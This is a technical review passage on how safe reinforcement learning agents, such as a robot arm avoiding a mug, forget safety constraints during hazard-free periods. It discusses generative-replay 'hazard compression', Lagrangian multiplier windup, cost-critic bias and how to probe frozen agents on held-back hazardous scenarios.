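The agent's behavior during the gap also matters. If the shortest path to the faucet runs through the place where the mug used to stand, reward will push the agent toward the unsafe movement. Otherwise, the constraint can fade only through accidental changes in the network. The researchers could test both cases by varying where the mug stands in the first and last phases. They could also fill the gap with a different task, such as closing the drawer without a mug, which is closer to how a working robot would go a long time without encountering the hazard.

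The share of episodes in which the mug tilts beyond a set angle is a more stable measure than average tilt, which a few overturned mugs can dominate. In the 2026 study, the standard deviation of CPO's cost was larger than its average. With 100 test episodes, the standard error of the share is at most five percentage points. The researchers should also report the success rate at every gap length, since an arm that has lost its skill may leave the mug upright only because it never reaches it.

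Turning learning off is especially important for algorithms with an adjustable penalty. In its simplest form, PPO-Lag updates the penalty weight λ as follows:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big)$$

*C* is the current average cost per episode, *d* is the limit, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With the mug gone, *C* is zero, so λ falls at every update. For the robot arm, Coursey and colleagues set η to 0.032 and *d* to 25, so λ would fall by 0.8 each time, and a λ of 4 would reach zero after five updates. From then on the algorithm no longer penalises cost, although the policy may still avoid the mug because of its earlier training. When the mug returns, the agent will keep violating the constraint until λ has grown. A long recovery may therefore come from the lost penalty as well as from a change in the policy, whereas a test with learning off measures only the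 policy. The researchers could also log λ to see during the gap that the algorithm had stopped enforcing the constraint.

### What the 2026 benchmarks offer

No benchmark published in 2026 appears to include a hazard that disappears for periods of different lengths and then returns. The closest experiments, by Anisimov and colleagues, switch agents between two tasks only once and return them to the old one only for testing. A later paper by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, extends this work from Frozen Lake to Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. It too tests whether an agent retains its old behaviour after adapting to a new task, but not how retention depends on the length of the hazard's absence.

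The main obstacle may have been computing time. In *MEAL*, a benchmark for teams of cooperating agents, Tomilin, Boogaard and colleagues (2026) note that most papers on continual reinforcement learning use only 3 to 10 tasks because longer sequences are impractical with simulators that run on ordinary processors. Coursey and colleagues needed 12 to 14 hours for one run of the robot arm's 12 million steps. At that speed, a gap of 100 million steps would take four to five days per run.

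Faster simulators make such gaps practical to test. *CRAX*, the safe reinforcement learning benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, runs on a graphics processor and simulates about a million steps per second in its Point Goal task, where a simple robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. At that rate, 100 million steps take under two minutes, not counting the time to train the network. None of the benchmark's tasks removes a hazard and then brings it back, but the number of obstacles in Point Goal is adjustable, so researchers could set it to zero during the gap.

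Point Goal would also suit the experiment because an agent that lost its constraint during the gap would earn almost the same reward as one that kept it. In one episode that the paper illustrates, an agent that ignored cost went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of them and reached 31. The researchers would therefore have to measure cost to tell whether an agent had kept its constraint.

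## Hazard compression: testing what a replay model still remembers

Testing an agent after a hazard-free gap shows whether its behaviour has changed. In some systems, a separate model supplies much of the agent's training data, so researchers can also check whether that model still produces examples of the hazard.

### How generative replay works

An ordinary replay buffer can only repeat the agent's past experience. Generative replay adds a model that learns from the stored experience and produces new examples resembling it. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (Wang, Frans and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The system adds random noise to a stored transition (one step's state, action, next state and reward), and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new transition, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise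 it predicts.

The agent stores real and synthetic transitions in separate buffers, each holding up to a million. Every 10,000 steps, the system retrains the diffusion model on the real buffer and generates new transitions for the synthetic one. Each training batch contains 128 transitions from each buffer. After 100,000 steps on a simulated four-legged walking task, the method scored 928, against 497 for REDQ, a strong algorithm that doesn't use generated data.

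Wang and colleagues also steer the generator toward transitions that should teach the agent the most. Their preferred guide is curiosity, measured as another network's error in predicting the next state. Steering could preserve a rare hazard if its outcome is hard to predict, or drop it if the network learned to predict it early in training. Steering also makes the generated transitions match the designers' request more closely, but it covers fewer kinds of transition.

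### The feedback loop

*Hazard Compression*, a paper on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports what happens when this method meets a safety constraint. The agent trains with a Lagrangian penalty, which turns the constrained problem into a single objective:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

*J* is the expected return (*R*) or cost (*C*), and *d* is the cost limit. The multiplier λ rises and falls with cost, as in PPO-Lag. The loop then runs as follows:

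1. The agent violates the constraint, and λ rises.
2. The penalty makes unsafe actions unattractive, so the agent stops taking them.
3. Hazardous transitions vanish from the real buffer.
4. The diffusion model retrains on that buffer and stops generating hazardous transitions.
5. The agent no longer trains on the hazard, from either source.

The researchers use the term "hazard compression" for a generator forgetting hazardous transitions. The first three steps also occur in an ordinary buffer, but the generator can make the shortage of hazardous transitions worse. Suppose 1% of the real transitions are hazardous and the generator produces none. If half of each batch is synthetic, hazards make up 0.5% of the training data. Wang and colleagues also tried batches that were three-quarters synthetic, which would reduce the share to 0.25%. A generator that produced hazards at their real rate would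 keep the share at 1%, and one steered toward hazards could raise it.

### What DiffHz measures

The paper's probe for this loss is DiffHz. The abstract describes it as the diffusion model's "hazard fidelity" and gives it as a percentage, but it contains no formula. One measure that would fit is the share of generated transitions that are hazardous. For *N* generated transitions *x*, it is

$$h_{\text{gen}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i)>0\big]$$

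where the bracket counts 1 if the transition has a cost and 0 if it does not. Another candidate is the ratio of this share to the hazardous share of the real buffer, *h*_gen/*h*_real. The word "fidelity" suits the ratio better, but the reported figures look more like shares.

The share of generated transitions that are hazardous falls whenever the agent becomes safer, even if the generator copies the buffer perfectly, but the ratio of that share to the share in the buffer falls only if the generator misrepresents the buffer. If 0.5% of both real and generated transitions are hazardous, the buffer holds too few hazardous examples and the designers need to store more. If 5% of real transitions but only 0.5% of generated ones are hazardous, the examples are in the buffer and the generator is failing to reproduce them. Researchers who use the probe should therefore report both shares.

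Either version is easy and safe to measure because the agent doesn't have to act. With 10,000 generated transitions and a true share of 0.6%, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points. The tester needs a rule for recognising a hazardous transition. For a speed limit, the tester can check the speed in the generated state. But Wang and colleagues' agents that learn from images generate compressed codes instead of readable states, so the tester would need a classifier.

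The generated hazards must also be realistic. Wang and colleagues checked 10,000 generated transitions by running each action from the same state in the simulator and comparing the simulated outcome with the generated one. A tester could apply this check to the hazardous transitions alone, because a generator might correctly show a robot moving too fast but follow it with an impossible next state.

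### What the experiments found

Under the Lagrangian penalty, DiffHz fell from 13.3% to 0.6%. A rare-event memory stores hazardous transitions and feeds them to the diffusion model whenever it retrains. With this memory added, DiffHz recovered to 8.6%, and constraint violations fell by 99.8% on a task where a robot must move without exceeding a speed limit.

The abstract does not specify whether the 13.3% came from earlier in the same run or from an agent trained without the penalty. In the second case, the constrained agent may have met few hazards, so the generator would have had less to forget. Dilution would also be slow with Wang and colleagues' settings, because their runs lasted 100,000 steps and a buffer of a million transitions never overflowed. If 13.3% of the first 10,000 transitions were hazardous and none of the later ones were, the share after 100,000 steps would still be 1.3%.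 Reaching 0.6% would take about 220,000 steps. If DiffHz is a share, the experiment presumably used a longer run or a smaller buffer, or hazardous transitions became rarer in the generator's output faster than in the buffer.

The recovery is good evidence that stored hazards help, but weaker evidence that the generator's forgetting caused the violations, because the rare-event memory also gives the agent more unsafe examples to learn from. A useful control would put the same stored transitions directly into the agent's batches and leave the generator unchanged. If violations fell just as much, it would show that the agent needed hazard data, regardless of the source.

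The two findings are also in tension, because an agent that often violates the constraint refills its buffer with hazardous transitions, which should keep DiffHz high. Both can be true if the agent alternates, as in Adventure Seeker, between quiet periods when the generator forgets the hazard and relapses when it relearns it, or if violations were rare throughout and the memory made them rarer still. A plot of DiffHz and violations over time would distinguish these cases.

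The abstract does not give the reward on the speed-limited task either, so incompetence could account for some of the 99.8% reduction.

*Hazard Compression* has a second version, with a different subtitle, that presents the result as a memorisation failure under a changing data distribution. It reports the same figures, so it adds no independent evidence. The abstracts describe two tasks and one replay method but do not give the number of runs.

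### When the multiplier is at fault

On the second task, the agent failed for a different reason. DiffHz stayed high, so the generator was still producing hazards, but λ diverged. The researchers attribute this to integral windup, a known problem in control engineering. The multiplier λ adds up every past excess of cost over the limit, so if the agent responds slowly, the sum grows far too large and takes a long time to come down.

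With the settings that Coursey and colleagues used for the robot arm, a cost of 125 against a limit of 25 would raise λ by 3.2 at each update, to 320 after 100 updates. Even if the agent's cost then fell to zero, λ would take another 400 updates to return to zero. During that time the penalty would far outweigh the reward, and the very large gradients could destabilise the network.

The researchers combined two remedies, warm-up and gradient clipping. Warm-up usually means holding the multiplier down at first so that the agent can learn the task, and gradient clipping caps the size of each update. Together they recovered 99.6% of the reward that an unconstrained agent earned and reduced cost by 76%. Whether that reduction satisfied the constraint depends on the starting cost. With a limit of 25, it would be enough for an agent that began at 100 but not for one that began at 200.

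Windup is one of several problems a multiplier can have. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) attributes the instability of Lagrangian methods to their non-convex objective, which means that alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier may not settle. An agent that remembers the hazard perfectly could still have an unstable multiplier.

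### Reading the two signals together

The researchers propose using DiffHz and the path of λ together as a diagnostic. Low DiffHz indicates that the generator has forgotten, and a diverging λ indicates a control failure. The abstract covers the first two rows of the table below, and the other two follow from how the signals work.

| DiffHz | Multiplier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Steady | The generator has lost the hazard |
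| High | Diverging | The agent has plenty of hazard data, but the penalty is out of control |
| Low | Diverging | The agent may have relapsed before new hazards reached the generator, or an excessive penalty may have stopped it from doing anything |
| High | Steady | Any violations have another cause, such as wrong cost estimates |

The first row also describes an agent that has been safe for a long time. In a hazard-free gap, λ falls to zero and stays there while hazards become rarer in the buffer, whether or not the policy still avoids them. Low DiffHz therefore shows that the agent is no longer practising the constraint, but it may have retained it.

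### Cost estimates for stored hazards

When an agent has no generator, a tester could often check its cost critic instead. Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms train this network to estimate how much cost the agent will incur after taking a given action in a given state. If the critic's cost estimate for a stored hazard falls to near zero, the agent has lost its internal warning about that hazard.

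A falling estimate is not always a mistake, because the critic predicts the cost under the current policy. If the policy has learned to recover from a dangerous state, the estimate for that state should fall. The tester therefore has to compare it with the truth:

$$b_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat Q^{c}_{t}(s_i,a_i)-G_t(s_i,a_i)\Big)$$

The first term is the critic's estimate at checkpoint *t* for a stored hazardous state and action. *G* is the average discounted cost of simulated episodes that start with that action and then follow the current policy. A negative *b* means the critic underestimates the danger.

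A cruder check needs no simulator. Costs are never negative, so the expected total cost of a stored action can't be lower than its immediate cost. If a stored action had an immediate cost of 90 because the arm knocked over the mug, and the critic now predicts a total of 20, the critic is wrong no matter how the policy has changed.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the critics' cost estimates with the true values for CPO and a multiplier method. They calculated the true values by averaging the cost of 1,000 episodes. Both critics consistently underestimated cost during training across several environments.

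Part of the cause is that an agent over its limit looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If two actions both have a true cost of 10 and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the lower estimate averages 9. The error then spreads to earlier states, as it does in Q-learning.

Underestimating cost does more harm than underestimating reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only needs to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that underestimates may approve unsafe ones. With a limit of 25, an action with a true cost of 30 passes if the critic underestimates it by 10. A tester should therefore check the size of the estimates as well as their order.

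Gao and colleagues corrected the bias by storing unsafe states in a memory and adding an extra cost whenever the agent came near one. Violations fell in their experiments, which used six runs per method. However, the memory holds unsafe states collected by the previous iteration's policy, so that they stay relevant to the current policy. In a long hazard-free phase, the memory would presumably empty and the extra cost would disappear.

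Their experiments also show that a high average estimate does not guarantee safety. When they replaced the extra cost with a fixed constant, the agent violated the constraint more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. An alarm should use the critic's error on specific hazardous states, because a critic can overestimate the danger of harmless states while underestimating that of hazardous ones.

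### Does the estimate drift before the behaviour?

Several recent papers support the idea that safe behaviour leaves these estimates short of data. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described a paradox in which an agent needs many dangerous samples to learn what to avoid. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) study feasibility functions, which estimate whether an agent can still stay within its constraints from a given state. They prove that the upper bound on the estimation error grows as the proportion of violating samples shrinks, though a looser bound does not guarantee a larger error. They add a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first, an approach that is acceptable in a simulator.

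*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) includes an experiment on the extreme case, in which the training data contains only safe samples. A simulated ant had to run around a circle without crossing a left or right boundary. An existing method, FISOR, could not tell whether the ant could stay safe from a given state, and its policy often broke the constraint. With many unsafe samples added, the same method performed well. The experiment shows what a critic fails to learn from safe data, but it doesn't measure how fast a critic forgets, because FISOR had not been trained on the hazard beforehand.

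Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, blame biased cost estimates for some of the violations in algorithms that train from a replay buffer. Gao and colleagues found that violations fell when they reduced the bias. Both findings suggest that wrong estimates cause violations, but neither shows that a tester could have seen the estimates drift in time to act.

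In algorithms that train a policy on a critic's estimates, an error in the critic may give some warning, because it changes the policy only through later updates. But training on safe states can also shift the policy's response to the hazard directly, while the critic's estimates stay accurate. The probability of a forbidden action, which Saunders and colleagues read from their Pong agent, would show this shift.

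*Don't Trade Off Safety* suggests another signal, the disagreement among several cost critics. Its method adds a multiple of this disagreement to the critics' average estimate, so uncertain actions get higher cost estimates. A tester could track the disagreement on stored hazards without running any episodes. However, the critics all learn from the same buffer, so they could drift the same way and still agree.

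To study timing, researchers could train an agent with generative replay through a hazard-free gap and record four quantities each time the generator retrains: the hazardous share of the real buffer, DiffHz, the critic's error on a fixed set of hazardous states that no network trains on, and the number of constraint violations by a frozen copy of the agent when the hazard is present. The buffer share should change first, and it is easy to log. Retraining every 10,000 steps gives only ten readings in a run of 100,000, so the researchers would need longer runs or extra tests between retrainings. If the frozen copies began to violate the constraint while DiffHz and the critic's error were still normal, the policy would have lost the constraint through changes to its own weights, and a monitor on the generator or the critic would have missed this.

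## Probing with held-back hazardous scenarios

Checks on a generator or a cost critic show what information is still available for training an agent, but not how the agent would act when faced with the hazard. The safest way to find out is to test a frozen copy of the agent in a simulator on held-back scenarios, which are hazardous situations that never appear in its training.

### The procedure

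1. Collect hazardous starting states, such as a robot arm about to reach past a mug, and save each one with enough information to restore it exactly.
2. Run the agent from each state soon after it has learned the constraint. Keep the states it handles safely, and record its cost and success rate as a baseline.
3. At regular intervals in later training, copy the agent and freeze the copy's weights.
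4. Run the copy from the stored states in simulation, with any shield turned off, and record cost and success.
5. Keep the resulting episodes away from every process that trains the agent.
6. Compare the results with the baseline. If the cost has risen, stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

A stored state alone does not determine what happens next, because the simulator also generates random events. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a simulator state plus a key that fixes all of these events. The agent must also take its most probable action at every step, so a given agent always produces the same episode from a given test case. If the result differs between two checkpoints, the agent has changed. But one key covers only one course of events, so a tester should store several keys for each state.

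Some simulators can't load a saved state. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) describes a workaround for a card game. The system stores the random seed and the list of actions that led to a situation, replays them, and compares the resulting observation with a stored fingerprint. If the agent has a recurrent memory, like the one in Pong, a tester could also feed it the replayed observations to restore its memory.

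The copy being tested should choose its actions the same way the agent will in use. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a system that trains humanoid robots to track recorded movements, measures the deployed policy's failures separately because failure counts from training come from a noisy policy practising under randomised conditions.

Step 2 matters because failing an impossible scenario doesn't show that an agent has forgotten anything. Betten and colleagues collected failures of a single strong policy in four small Atari-style games and had 15 strong policies try the same situations. The share of situations that at least one policy survived ranged from about 38% in Space Invaders to 89% in Seaquest, and they suspect that many of the rest were impossible. The best way to measure retention is to compare the agent with itself at the time it knew the constraint, because if it handled a situation then and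 fails now, it has lost something.

If the agent always had a 5% chance of failing in each situation, keeping only the situations it passed would make the baseline look perfect, and later failures at the same 5% rate would look like forgetting. The tester should therefore measure the baseline again with fresh random keys after choosing the situations.

### Finding failures through weaker agents

If an agent fails only in a few unusual situations, the tester also needs a way to find those situations. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used data from earlier, weaker versions of an agent to find the rare failures of later ones.

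The experiments used two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing from a random initial pose and failed if the humanoid fell. After about 275,000 training episodes, the humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so a classifier trained on its own failures would have had almost no examples to learn from.

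Agents fail more often early in training, and Uesato and colleagues assumed that these failures are related to those of the finished agent. They recorded the starting condition and outcome of each training episode, leaving out the very beginning of training, and fitted a neural network to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To search for a failure, they sampled 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses as starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

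They compared this search with random testing and replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The table gives the median over five agents of the expected number of episodes, and then the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
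| First failure, replaying training failures | No better than random | 10,000 |
| First failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the search took an average of 6 minutes in the median case, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the search was still 61 times faster.

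A search of this kind exaggerates how often the agent fails, because it looks only where failures are likely. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew ordinary starting conditions *X*, kept each with probability *f*(*X*)^α, where *f* is the predicted chance of failure, and ran *T* episodes from those they kept. They then gave less weight to failures from conditions that they had been more likely to keep:

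$$\hat P=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{f(X_t)^{\alpha}}$$

*C* is 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is the average of *f*^α over a large sample of ordinary conditions. Estimating *Z* takes little compute because it requires no episodes. When the predictor is exact, α = ½ gives the most precise estimate.

Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard, with a 25% chance of failure, and the rest have a 0.01% chance. With α = ½, the tester keeps half of the hard conditions and 1% of the easy ones. Hard conditions then make up about a third of the test episodes instead of 1%. *Z* is 0.0149, so each failure on a hard condition counts as 0.03 and each on an easy one as 1.49. The estimate averages 0.26%, which is the true rate.

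The method's weak point is the large weight it gives to easy conditions. If the predictor rates a dangerous condition as easy, the tester will seldom try it. Most estimates will then be too low, but a single failure there will make the estimate far too high. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reduces this risk by mixing ordinary sampling into the search. If a tenth of the starting conditions come from the ordinary distribution, no failure can have a weight above 10.

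Uesato and colleagues also applied their method to 50 checkpoints spread over the humanoid's training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it gave no basis for choosing among those. With the predictor, the researchers picked one that was more than three times as reliable. They then ran 160,000 episodes on each checkpoint and found that reliability did not rise steadily with training, so the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice. Some of that unevenness is noise, since an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes will fail only one or two times in 160,000 on average. The result is still relevant to forgetting because these agents never changed task.

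### Do forgetting agents fail like beginners?

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not work if the tested agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker, related agents. An agent that is losing a constraint may fail in different situations from one that is still learning it. For example, a driving agent early in training crashes on sharp bends because they are difficult, while one that has spent a million steps on straight roads might crash on gentle bends.

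Betten and colleagues measured how often situations that defeat one policy also defeat others, though they compared only strong policies for the same game. These situations defeated about 88% of 20 other policies in Space Invaders but only about 25% in Breakout. When they chose situations that had defeated many of 15 policies, the other policies failed more often in all four games, by 6 to 23 percentage points in one set of tests.

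To find forgotten constraints, a tester could train several copies of the agent after it learns the constraint, keeping the hazard absent for a long time so that they forget it. The tester would then record where the copies fail and train the predictor on those failures. Training the copies takes computing time, but their failures cause no harm in a simulator.

Later researchers have found other ways to obtain useful relatives. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, adapt the sampling at each step of an episode. They report more accurate estimates than random testing and earlier importance sampling on four systems. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create a failure-prone relative by altering a language model's weights,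 and evaluate the method on events as rare as one in a billion. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) amplifies a model's tendency to fail; in one example, 124 of the amplified model's 1,024 answers were failures. The method then extrapolates to the original model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly. It cross-checks the result with importance sampling on the same answers, though this can miss failures that the amplified model rarely produces.

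In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) retrain the predictor after each round on the outcomes of the latest policy, for 6 rounds with a four-legged robot and 17 with a robot arm. This avoids relying on how early policies failed, but the predictor needs enough fresh failures to learn from. Its output isn't a calibrated probability, so they use it only to rank situations by risk.

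### How a probe turns into rehearsal

He and colleagues look for dangerous situations to train on. *BlinkMimic* similarly directs 15% of training restarts to the places where the deployed policy failed, and the Slay the Spire system starts up to half of its episodes from stored situations. Training on such situations is a sensible way to improve an agent, but a situation the agent practises can't show what happens to a constraint without practice.

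The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose a tester runs 59 probes of 500 steps each after every 100,000 training steps. If the software writes these 29,500 steps to the replay buffer, about 23% of the buffer's contents will come from the hazard. The agent will probably keep its constraint, and the tester will conclude that the constraint survives a long hazard-free gap, even though nothing will maintain it once the agent is in use and the tests stop.

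Probe data can also leak without entering the buffer. If the probe's cost is used to update the multiplier in a Lagrangian method, the penalty stays high through a gap in which it would otherwise have fallen to zero. Developers also fit the agent to the probes if they choose the learning rate or checkpoint that scores best on them. They should then measure the chosen agent on scenarios that played no part in the choice.

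Uesato and colleagues' experiments show how testing an agent only on situations where it failed in training can mislead. One of the five humanoid agents no longer fell from any starting condition that had caused a failure in training, but it still fell from others. In driving, fewer than 20 of the situations that had caused training failures could occur under the test conditions, and none made the finished agent crash. A tester who used only these situations would have declared both agents safe.

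A tester without enough held-back scenarios could use old training scenarios, provided the agent no longer trains on them. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, measured forgetting in an image classifier on both held-out images and images from its training set. The lowest accuracy on earlier tasks was 0.5% for both, but the largest drop within 100 updates was about 80 percentage points on training images and 65 on held-out ones. They suggest that training data can be used to monitor forgetting, though it tends to overestimate it. Old training scenarios will show whether a learned response has faded, but not whether the agent was safe in similar situations to begin with.

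A team that wants both practice and measurement can divide its scenarios into a practice set and a sealed set. It should divide them by type of situation, because two scenarios that differ only by a centimetre in the mug's position are nearly the same, and practising one would also be practice for the other. When a test on the sealed set reveals a loss, the team can retrain on the practice set and then test on the sealed set again.

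### How many probes

If an agent fails in a fraction *q* of its encounters with a hazard, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent probes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With *q* = 0.05, the formula gives 59. If the hazard arises once in 1,000 ordinary episodes, an ordinary episode ends in failure with probability 0.00005, and the formula gives about 60,000 episodes.

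| Failures per hazard encounter | Probes needed | Ordinary episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 60,000 |
| 1% | 299 | About 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 3 million |

The saving is a factor of 1,000 in every row because it comes entirely from starting each episode at the hazard. Even after 59 probes without a failure, the tester can only rule out failure rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. An agent that injures someone in 2% of encounters would pass all 59 probes about 30% of the time.

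The calculation assumes that an agent that still has its constraint never fails. If it fails 1% of the time, 59 probes will show at least one failure in about 45% of sessions, and most alarms will be false. Raising the alarm only at three failures cuts false alarms to 2% of sessions, but then an agent that fails 5% of the time triggers it in only 57% of sessions. With 200 probes and an alarm at six failures, the false alarm rate is 1.6%, and an agent that fails 5% of the time triggers the alarm in 94% of sessions. Separating a 5% failure rate from a 1% rate therefore takes more than three times as many probes as separating it from zero.

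### How soon a probe detects the loss

Suppose a tester runs a session of probes every *K* steps, and each session detects the loss with probability *p*. If forgetting starts at a random moment between sessions, the next one is on average *K*/2 steps away. The tester needs an average of 1/*p* sessions, so 1/*p* − 1 further intervals pass after that first session. The expected delay is

$$\frac{K}{2}+K\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)=K\Big(\frac1p-\frac12\Big)$$

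In quality control, the out-of-control average run length is the mean number of samples between a shift in a process and the alarm. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) explains that engineers weigh it against the average time between false alarms, because improving one tends to worsen the other. Here the out-of-control average run length is 1/*p*.

If an agent has begun to fail in 5% of encounters with the hazard and is probed every *K* = 100,000 steps, 59 probes per round detect the problem after about 55,000 steps on average, and 20 probes detect it after about 106,000. Without probes, if the hazard arises in one episode in 1,000 and episodes last 500 steps, the first failure would take 10 million steps on average and would happen in a real encounter with the hazard.

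With a fixed budget of probes, it is better to spread them out:

| Probes per session | Steps between sessions | Chance that a session detects the loss | Expected delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 100,000 | 95% | 55,000 |
| 20 | 33,900 | 64% | 36,000 |
| 1 | 1,695 | 5% | 33,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first division, and a single probe per session would be awkward to run. If the agent sometimes fails even when it has retained the constraint, the tester also has to pool results from several sessions before raising an alarm.

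The formula assumes that sessions are independent and that forgetting persists once it starts, and either assumption may not hold. If the tester reuses the same 20 states and keys and the agent always takes its most probable action, then when one session misses the loss, later ones will too, until the agent changes further. Drawing a different 20 from a larger store each time avoids this. If the agent loses its constraint and recovers it before the next session, the tester will miss the lapse.

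### What sparse testing misses

Such temporary losses are common in image classifiers. De Lange and colleagues used experience replay to train networks on a series of tasks. They tested after every update, rather than only at the end of each task, and found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered. They named this the stability gap.

They then repeated the measurements with less frequent tests. The table gives the lowest accuracy measured on earlier tasks under each schedule, averaged over those tasks and five runs. One benchmark uses handwritten digits and the other uses photographs.

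| Updates between tests | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 91.3% | 3.6% |

For the photographs, the usual measure, average accuracy at the end of training, was 32.9%, which did not show that accuracy on old tasks had earlier been close to zero. In two of the five runs on a third benchmark, testing every 100 updates missed a collapse to zero accuracy on one task, so whether a tester saw the collapse depended on the run's random seed.

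De Lange and colleagues trace the gap to how replay works. When a new task begins, the network already handles the stored examples well, so they produce almost no correction. Updates for the new task dominate until the network has lost enough of the old skill for the stored examples to produce large errors, and then it relearns. The gap was larger when the tasks were less alike. The lowest accuracy was 94.3% when digits were rotated by 10 degrees between tasks and 69.2% when they were rotated by 80 degrees, while average final accuracy fell by only 6.6 points.

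In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) found the same pattern. They made three tasks from each of two pole-balancing problems by rotating or reflecting the numbers that describe the state, which left the physics and rewards unchanged. The agents kept training on every earlier task in equal proportion. During the first 30,000 steps of each task, the researchers tested the agents on all tasks every 15 steps, over 15 episodes. All four algorithms, including DQN, dropped sharply on old tasks after at least one change of task, then recovered partially or completely. These results are averages over 50 runs per algorithm, and the pattern held when the researchers kept the replay buffers and the optimiser's settings across task changes.

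They also tested policies whose weights lay on a straight line between the saved checkpoints. For two algorithms, these policies performed about as well on the first task as the checkpoints did, although the agents had done much worse between checkpoints during training. A tester who has only the checkpoints therefore can't reconstruct that drop in performance.

Pusch and colleagues measured reward, so whether a safety constraint lapses in the same way remains untested. Their agents could also relearn from the old tasks, whereas nothing in a hazard-free gap restores the constraint, so the early drop could become permanent. When De Lange and colleagues trained a network on the digits without replay, it lost up to 86 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks within ten updates.

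This is a reason to use an uneven schedule. A tester could probe the agent 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps after each change of task, and then every 100,000 steps. If a constraint lapses for 5,000 steps at a random time, probing every 100,000 steps has at most a 5% chance of catching it. That chance is close to zero if lapses begin when tasks change and the tester probes at the ends of tasks.

The size of the temporary drop also depends on how abruptly the training changes. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a classifier experiment in which the drop was much smaller when the new task's examples gained weight gradually than when the switch was sudden. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) notes that researchers have also seen this stability gap in large language models.

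A temporary lapse is dangerous only if the agent acts in the world while it is learning. A robot that trains overnight in a simulator and works by day with a frozen policy needs that policy probed before each shift. A robot that updates itself on the job needs frequent probes. Testing every 15 steps, as Pusch and colleagues did, took 90,000 test episodes for every 30,000 training steps, which is feasible for balancing a pole but not for most robots. De Lange and colleagues suggest running the tests on a separate processor while training continues, in which case the length of each test session determines how often the tester can probe. They also found that 1,000 images per task gave nearly the same results as the full test set, while 100 images made performance drops look larger than they were.

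### Hazards that nobody stored

Probes can cover only the hazards that someone has thought of or already met. Checking every safety-critical state, as Anisimov and colleagues did, works only in small, discrete worlds. Search methods widen coverage but rely on guesses about where to look. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a search method that starts at the boundaries of the test-case space and lets testers redirect it if they expect failures elsewhere.

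A monitor trained only on successful episodes does not need a list of hazards. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents one for robots that learn by imitation, on the grounds that listing every possible failure is practically infeasible. The monitor flags episodes that look unlike the successful ones. Its average best balanced accuracy in simulation was about 76%, against 50% for guessing. Such a monitor can detect a hazard that nobody stored, but only once the robot meets it, when there may be little time to react.

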